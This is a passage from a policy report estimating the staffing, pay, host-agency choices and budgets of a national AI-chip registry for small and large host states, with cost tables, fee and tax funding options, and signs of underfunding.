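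The Institute for Progress published the $84 million figure to argue for more funding, and based it on interviews with AI testing organizations and on staffing at similar bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The figure also covers work that a registry wouldn't do, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A registry can't scale its own budget from this total, but it can use the staffing assumptions.

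The estimate assumes each employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits and other overheads bring the full cost to about $350,000 per employee. At that rate, CAISI could employ at most 43 people on its current budget if it bought no computing power and hired no contractors. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior engineers.

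It also assumes one leadership or support post for every six to ten technical staff. Applying this ratio to the posts estimated so far, which exclude managers and general administration, adds two to four people at the small host and four to nine at the large one.

### Where government pay falls short

A government can match typical pay for most of the people a registry needs. According to US labor statistics, median pay in 2024 was roughly $75,000 for network support technicians (whose work is close to a data center technician's), $110,000 for electrical engineers and $155,000 for computer hardware engineers. All three figures are below the top of the federal pay scale, though a junior grade may still pay too little. Since 2024, the construction boom has probably raised pay for people who can build and run data centers.

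The pay gap is widest for experienced hardware-security engineers, who can tell whether someone has tampered with a chip or extracted its private key. The medians leave out company shares, which make up much of the pay at large chip and cloud companies. With shares, these engineers can often earn $300,000 or more. The Institute for Progress concludes that CAISI will have to use existing special hiring powers to pay its senior researchers and team leaders above the ordinary federal limit.

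A registry needs few people at this level. If the large host paid three specialists $150,000 a year each above its normal scale, it would spend an extra $450,000 a year, or 3–4 percent of the cost of its estimated posts. Giving everyone the same raise would cost $5.6–7.8 million a year. Even the small host could therefore afford a special pay scale limited to hardware security and perhaps lead auditors.

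Better pay helps the registry keep its specialists and what they have learned. It also protects auditors' independence, because an auditor who hopes to double their salary by joining an operator has a reason to go easy on that operator. For a year or two after auditors leave, the registry should still bar them from working for companies they inspected, and pay them something for the restriction.

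Higher pay can't protect staff from being forced out after a change of leadership. Bloomberg's sources said that BIS had forced out some of those who left, and nine of the senior officials who departed had worked there for ten years or more. A state that wants to keep its auditors when the government changes has to give them job security in law.

Paying for staff out of fines would be a mistake. In Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Penalties in BIS cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a registry can't plan salaries around income that changes twentyfold in a year. Auditors whose jobs depended on fines would also have a reason to find violations, and the registry would run out of money if it deterred smuggling.

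### Borrowing staff

Secondment, in which another organization lends an employee for a fixed period, is the quickest way to find trained staff. A customs service can lend records auditors, and a justice ministry can lend lawyers. The Institute for Progress mentions similar arrangements as a stopgap for CAISI, but calls them piecemeal and says they would not be enough to staff even the limited version.

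The main drawback of secondment is lost knowledge. Six months of training takes up a quarter of a two-year secondment but only a twelfth of a six-year career. Secondment therefore suits work that peaks before launch, such as drafting regulations, better than inspection. If the registry borrows auditors, it should pair each with a permanent employee and stagger the auditors' departures.

A secondee's independence depends on who will employ them afterwards. An official from the tax authority has little reason to favor a data center, but an engineer on loan from a cloud company will return to an employer that the registry inspects, and may have seen the chip counts of that employer's competitors. Operators can help train auditors, but they shouldn't lend staff for inspections or for work on the national list. The same objection applies to the industry-funded foundation that the Institute for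 Progress proposes as a source of fellowships for CAISI. Industry money might pay for training courses, but it shouldn't pay for inspectors.

Contractors are useful for short, well-defined jobs, such as taking the initial inventory and installing meters, but less useful for deciding what the registry needs. The Commerce Department hired a contractor to help plan the structure and staffing of its supply-chain office, but the study didn't cover the rest of BIS, which still had no long-term plan.

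Contractors take their experience with them when they leave, unless the contract requires them to hand over their data, procedures and test equipment and to train permanent staff. Their independence is also harder to check than an employee's, since an inspection or engineering firm may also work for operators. The registry should ask for a full client list, and should itself choose the samples and make the final judgment on each discrepancy. Otherwise, a firm that does the work for several years will know more about the country's chips than the government does, and can use that advantage to raise its price.

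The registry could hire temporary staff for the rush before launch, then keep the best of them as permanent posts open up. BIS did something similar after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when it used emergency funding to create 57 temporary posts. Within two years it had moved 56 of those hires into vacant permanent posts.

### Where to house the registry

A state without a strong technology regulator will probably put its registry inside an existing agency. This saves money on payroll, offices and legal services, but the registry takes on the agency's loyalties and staffing problems.

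| Host | What it already has | Risk to independence | Effect on retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy ministry or regulator | Metering engineers, electricity data | May be courting data centers as investors or grid customers | Keeps power expertise, but has to build up auditing |
| Customs service | Import records, search powers, experience with smugglers | Pressure to clear goods quickly, exposure to bribery | Often rotates officers, who take what they have learned with them |
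| Nuclear regulator | Material accounts, seals, experience with foreign inspectors | Low if the law already protects it from operators and ministers | Keeps inspection skills, but may move staff to reactors in a shortage |

A nuclear regulator is the best fit for a treaty-grade registry, since foreign governments may already trust its accounts. The main danger is that reactor safety will come first when money is short. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) cites GAO as reporting that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had cut back its oversight and lost more staff than it had recently gained. A chip registry inside such an agency would compete for staff with nuclear work, where failures are far more dangerous.

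Customs is a better choice if the registry mainly supports export controls. Its officers already deal with false paperwork, and most countries have a customs service even if they have no reactors. Auditors would need a separate career path so that they weren't transferred to a border post just after qualifying. The registry should also vary which auditors visit each operator to make bribery harder.

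An energy agency is the weakest host for the registry if it also promotes data centers. It can still lend power engineers and share meter readings if the registry reports to another body. A ministry that promotes technology sales has a similar conflict. BIS is part of a department that is trying both to increase exports of American AI chips and to stop some of them from reaching China, so its leaders have to trade one goal against the other.

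Whichever agency hosts the registry, the law should give it its own budget line and a director with a fixed term whom ministers can't dismiss over an unwelcome finding. The host agency should also need the director's consent to move the registry's auditors to other work. These protections cost almost nothing, but they are much easier to obtain before the registry has issued any embarrassing findings.

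## Putting together a budget for a small and a large host state

At US prices, a credible registry would cost the small host about $6–10 million a year and the large host about $15–23 million. Before launch, the small host would also spend $9–17 million and the large host $12–21 million. The large host has ten times as many chips, but its registry costs only a little over twice as much to run, so the small host pays more than four times as much per chip.

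### Posts and pay

As with the office posts, the low case is an auditing registry that borrows some services, and the high case is a self-sufficient, treaty-grade registry.

| Posts | Small, low | Small, high | Large, low | Large, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field auditors | 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Power-metering engineers | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Engineers for location checks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Legal | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
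| Filing and mismatches | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Analysis of outside data | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| IT system | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Security | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Managers and administration | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 18 | 27 | 41 | 63 |

The large host's high case includes two more auditors than its visit schedule requires, to cover for people who leave and for trainees. Every case also includes enough field days for the auditors to visit a random tenth of the small holders.

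A post costs $300,000 at US prices, and a host with lower wages would pay less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), which sets the fees US licensees pay, implies about $228,000 a year in pay and benefits for each employee who works directly on licensing, inspection and similar tasks. That leaves about $72,000 of the $300,000 for everything else. As a rough estimate, a host that paid a third of US wages and the same for everything else would spend about $150,000 per post. The one-third ratio is an assumption, and a real host should replace it with its own pay scale.

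The same rule shows how easy it is to count overhead twice. The NRC charges $337 an hour for its staff, or nearly $500,000 a year per direct employee, because the rate also covers managers, support staff, rent and computers. Anyone using such a rate should apply it only to the posts that do the registry's own work. In the small host's low case, that gives $8 million for 16 posts, compared with $5.4 million for all 18 posts at $300,000 each. An independent authority that has to buy all its own services could end up closer to $8 million.

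### The running cost

| $ million a year | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at $300,000 | 5.4–8.1 | 12.3–18.9 |
| Running the IT system | 0.5–1.5 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Saving for replacement meters | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Reserve for investigations | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6–1.3 |
| Total | 6.4–10.4 | 15.0–23.3 |
| Total with posts at $150,000 | 3.5–6.0 | 8.6–13.2 |

The budget has no separate line for travel because the cost per post already includes it. Travel is also a small expense. At an assumed $250 per field day, routine visits would cost $72,000 a year in the small host state and $270,000 in the large one. The IT line can cover the rented servers for location checks, which IAPS expects to be cheap.

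The reserve pays for one unplanned site visit a month for each analyst, at $27,000 a visit. Leads arrive unevenly, so it makes sense to hold the reserve as money rather than permanent posts. The registry can then pay for overtime, contractors or auditors on loan from customs when several leads arrive at once.

### Set-up and the first year

During set-up, the registry has to pay for early staff, drafting and software before it receives any filings. It pays for meters and the starting inventory once operators have declared their sites.

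| $ million, paid once | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hired before launch | 4.5–5.3 | 7.4–9.6 |
| Three extra lawyers for 18 months | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Building the IT system | 3.0–10.0 | 3.0–10.0 |
| Total before launch | 8.9–16.7 | 11.8–21.0 |
| Meters | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| Extra engineers to set up the meters | 0 | 1.8 |
| Starting inventory | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| Total after launch | 2.3 | 25.0 |

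In its first year of operation, the small host would therefore spend $8.7–12.7 million, about $2 million more than in later years. The large host would spend $40–48 million if it did all the site work at once, or about $28–36 million in each of two years if it spread the work out. The large host could also make operators buy the meters, which would reduce public spending by $16 million.

The meter prices are the least reliable numbers in the table, and a quote from one supplier for one real site would improve them more than any further calculation. Software is the largest uncertainty for the small host, because the costs of adapting an existing product and building a new one differ by $7 million, about a year's running cost.

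### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the low case, $6.4 million a year for the small host and $15 million for the large one, and changes one input at a time.

| Change in $ million a year | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Run only a filing office | −3.5 | −10.3 |
| Run a treaty-grade registry with its own services | +4.0 | +8.3 |
| Pay $150,000 per post | −2.9 | −6.4 |
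| Pay $400,000 per post, as the UK regulator does | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| Double the visits to each site | +0.9 | +3.2 |
| Halve the visits to each site | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Get 52 field days from each auditor instead of 100 | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| Exempt holders with fewer than 1,000 chips | −0.1 | −1.1 |

The registry's level of ambition affects its cost most, followed by pay. Moving from a filing office to a treaty-grade registry raises the cost from $2.9 million to $10.4 million in the small host state and from $4.7 million to $23.3 million in the large one. A government can choose its level of ambition but has much less control over engineers' and lawyers' pay.

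The filing office in this comparison has 8 posts in the small host state and 14 in the large one. It has no auditors, engineers or analysts, and it doesn't investigate mismatched shipments. CBO's figure for the Chip Security Act, $2.4 million a year for ten staff, is in the same range.

As a cheap step between filing and auditing, Avellar proposes tracing a random sample of chips through the paperwork, from the manufacturer's contract through shipping manifests and transport logs to the data center's intake record. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already trace goods this way. The small host receives about 100 consignments a year, so tracing one chip from each, at two days per chip, would take one more employee and cost $0.3 million. This could reveal a shipment whose papers end at a freight company, but not a chip that left the data center after someone had signed for it.

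Money may not be enough to build a treaty-grade registry. Ansari describes a four-level AI auditing scheme from Brundage and colleagues. Its top level combines short-notice inspections with hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues call the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A rival state might still want that assurance, so the treaty-grade estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

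Halving the number of visits would save the large host only $1.8 million, or 12 percent of its budget, and the small host almost nothing, because auditors fill only about a quarter of the posts. The case for replacing visits with location checks is stronger for US export enforcement, the subject of CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than location checks in any of them.

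CSET also judged some cheaper substitutes for site visits too insecure to rely on: mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software. A registry could still use video to decide where to send auditors, but a budget that replaced most visits with video would be hard to defend to another government.

### Where to set the threshold

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that governments could set the registration threshold fairly low, because managing the registry would cost little. The 2025 paper also notes that a low threshold makes it easier to extend oversight to small holders later. The estimates here mostly support the claim about cost. Including small clusters costs the large host about $1.1 million a year, or 7 percent of its budget. Two-thirds of that pays for lawyers to handle contested penalties, so the host could save much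 of it by warning small holders before fining them.

Small clusters still cost the registry about $54 a year per chip, seven times the large host's average. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offering them remote access to large data centers instead. That would make chips easier to track, but saving $1.1 million is a poor reason to stop universities from owning their own machines.

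The threshold should be set in chips, not megawatts. Scher and Thiergart warn that a duty covering every data center above about 5 megawatts would apply to hundreds or thousands of sites worldwide, most of them without AI chips. If only one in five such sites in the large host had AI chips, auditors would have to rule out 240 extra buildings, and sending two people to each for a day would cost $1.4 million.

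### The smallest credible office

The large host has ten times as many chips as the small one but needs only 2.4 times as many legal, data, IT and security staff. In the low case, the large host has 19 of these posts, and cutting them in proportion to chips would leave the small host with two people. One would have to write the rules, argue the appeals and secure the database. The other would have to approve every change to the record, including changes they had made themselves.

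These jobs are no smaller for a small registry, because the work comes from having a registry at all. A law on entry powers takes as long to draft for one site as for 60. A second person has to approve write-offs whether there are 10,000 a year or 100, and a small database needs the same protection against a foreign intelligence service as a large one.

A country with a single data center of 20,000 chips would still need the small host's eight office posts, plus two auditors, a power engineer and a director. Those 12 posts and basic IT would cost about $4.1 million a year, even if the country borrowed all the other staff it needed. That is about $205 per chip, compared with $32 in the small host and $7.50 in the large one, both in the low case. A government in this position should consider carefully whether it needs more than a filing office.

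### Sharing a registry with neighbors

Small hosts could reduce this disadvantage by sharing a registry. Southeast Asia is an obvious place to try this because Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are neighbors and are four of the five countries in the US licensing rule of November 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule raises questions about enforcement capacity and compliance costs, and a joint registry would affect both.

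Four neighbors that each ran a registry like the small host's low case would together employ 72 people and spend about $25.5 million a year. A shared body could do the same work with about 38 people: 12 auditors, 5 engineers, 17 office staff and 4 managers. If each member kept two officials at home to exercise entry powers and issue penalties, the total would be 46. Including $0.4 million for flights, the four would spend about $16.6 million a year, or $4.2 million each instead of $6.4 million. They would also build one IT system instead of four, saving $9–30 million before launch.

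The number of lawyers falls least in this calculation, because each country has its own courts and its own rules on searching buildings. The saving would also be smaller if auditors spent many working days travelling.

Auditors might be more independent, since an auditor from one member state has less reason to protect a data center in another. But the members would compete for the same investment, and each would give its neighbors a say in who sees its national list. One security breach would expose all four lists. Leaving would also be expensive, as the UK found when it had to replace Euratom's nuclear accounting with its own.

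In a more modest arrangement, members would keep their own lists and share only the location checks and the security team. That would replace 16 posts with 6 and save each member about $750,000 a year. It would fit CSET's advice that a trusted third party should run the location servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Outside help could get such a project started. CNAS suggested that BIS staff train export officers in countries that set up their own checks, and that the US offer incentives through a trade agreement. Six of the nine countries it named are in Southeast Asia. But a registry that relied on US money for its running costs would have trouble persuading China that it was neutral.

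### The cost compared with the chips

At $50,000 per chip, the small host's chips are worth $10 billion, so each $5 million of annual budget is 0.05 percent of their value. The full running cost is 0.06–0.10 percent of chip value for the small host and about 0.02 percent for the large host, whose chips are worth $100 billion.

The registry's cost as a share of chip value depends on the price of the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts 16 H100s at about $500,000 in mid-2025, or $31,000 each. At that price, the small host's registry would cost 0.10–0.17 percent of the value of its chips.

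Comparing the registry's yearly cost with the total value of the chips also makes it look cheaper than it is. If chips last five years, the small host's operators spend about $2 billion a year replacing them, and the registry costs 0.3–0.5 percent of that. But $32 per chip is only what an operator earns from renting one out for 16 hours at $2 an hour. The industry could clearly afford a registry. The government might not be able to, because the chips belong to companies, often foreign ones, and $6 million may be a lot for a ministry in a small country.

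### Fees or taxes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows how a regulator can charge the companies it inspects. Congress sets its budget, $971.5 million for fiscal year 2026, and the law requires the agency to recover nearly all of it from licensees, apart from certain excluded activities. About 19 percent comes from charges for specific work, such as application reviews and inspections. Another 65 percent comes from annual fees, which are about $5.6 million for each operating reactor. Most of the rest of the budget pays for excluded activities, including relief for small companies and an exemption for nonprofit educational institutions.

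With the same split, each main site would pay an annual fee of about $520,000 in the small host state and $160,000 in the large one. The small state's fee would be only 0.04 percent of the value of the chips at an average site.

Fees protect a registry from budget cuts only if the law lets it spend what it collects. The NRC can't freely spend its fees, because Congress decides its budget. The president can also limit what it charges. A 2025 executive order led the agency to cap its fees for some safety reviews, partly to enforce deadlines. If a government capped the fees for site visits, the registry would have to find other money or shorten the visits.

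Charging by the hour also causes problems. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) rate, the 63 labor hours of a site visit would cost the operator about $21,000, which gives it a reason to complain about thorough auditors. Hourly rates can rise even while the regulator shrinks. Although its underlying costs had fallen by 3 percent, the NRC raised its rate from $318 to $337 in 2026, mainly because it expected to have about 121 fewer direct staff to spread those costs over.

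Fees are a riskier source of income in a small country, where few companies pay them. The NRC divides its reactor fees among 95 reactors, so losing one would raise the others' fees by about 1 percent. If one of the small host's eight sites closed, fees for the other seven would rise by 14 percent. A company that ran four of the eight would provide half the fee income from main sites, which could influence how the registry's director treats it.

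Tax funding removes that pressure but leaves the registry exposed to the government, which may own a share of a data center or be trying to attract one. A minister who disliked a finding could freeze the registry's budget. If prices rose 3.8 percent a year, the rate the IAEA used in its planning, a five-year freeze would cut the purchasing power of the small host's budget by 17 percent, equivalent to three or four posts.

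A regional registry that relied on member contributions could face the same frozen budgets and unfunded work as the IAEA. The IAEA also ran short of cash in 2023, before its member states helped it the next year.

A mixed system is probably best. The law would set a flat annual fee per registered chip, the treasury would collect it, and the registry would receive a fixed budget for several years regardless of how much the fee raised. Operators would then gain nothing by arguing about how long a visit lasts. A fee per chip would give them a reason to underreport, but hiding 1,000 chips worth $50 million would save only about $32,000 a year. Taxes should pay for prosecutions and the search for undeclared sites, since honest operators would reasonably object to funding the pursuit of those who break the rules.

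### Signs that the money is running out

An underfunded registry can go on publishing reassuring totals for years, so its overseers should ask for figures that are harder to dress up.

Postponed visits are the easiest sign to spot. If the small host made 24 of its 32 planned visits and cut its item checks in proportion, its chance of detecting the loss of 1,000 chips within half a year would fall from 90 to 82 percent. With half the visits, it would fall to 68 percent. A registry should therefore publish both the number of visits it planned and the number it made.

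A shortage of office staff shows up as unresolved mismatches. The large host's seven filing staff have about 1,400 working days a year for 1,276 days of work. With one vacancy they would fall slightly behind, and with two they would be 276 days short, enough to leave about 55 of the year's 200 mismatched consignments unresolved. The age of the oldest open cases is a better sign of a shortage than the number of open cases, because staff under pressure tend to close the easy ones first. Poor management can produce the same backlog, as it did with the checks that BIS left open, so an overseer should find out the cause before paying for more staff.

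Repeated inspections of the same few sites are harder to notice, because the total number of visits can look normal. If the large host's auditors made all 120 visits but went only to the 30 sites nearest their office, half the country's chips would go a year without an inspection, and item checks could not detect a diversion from the other 30 sites. A list of every site with the date of its last visit would show this pattern. The registry should give the list to its overseers in confidence, because an operator could use it to guess which site will be inspected next.

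If managers spend the investigation reserve on routine visits or overdue salaries, that is also an early warning that the registry is short of permanent staff. Some of its analysts' leads will then go unexamined, a problem CSIS found at BIS in 2022.
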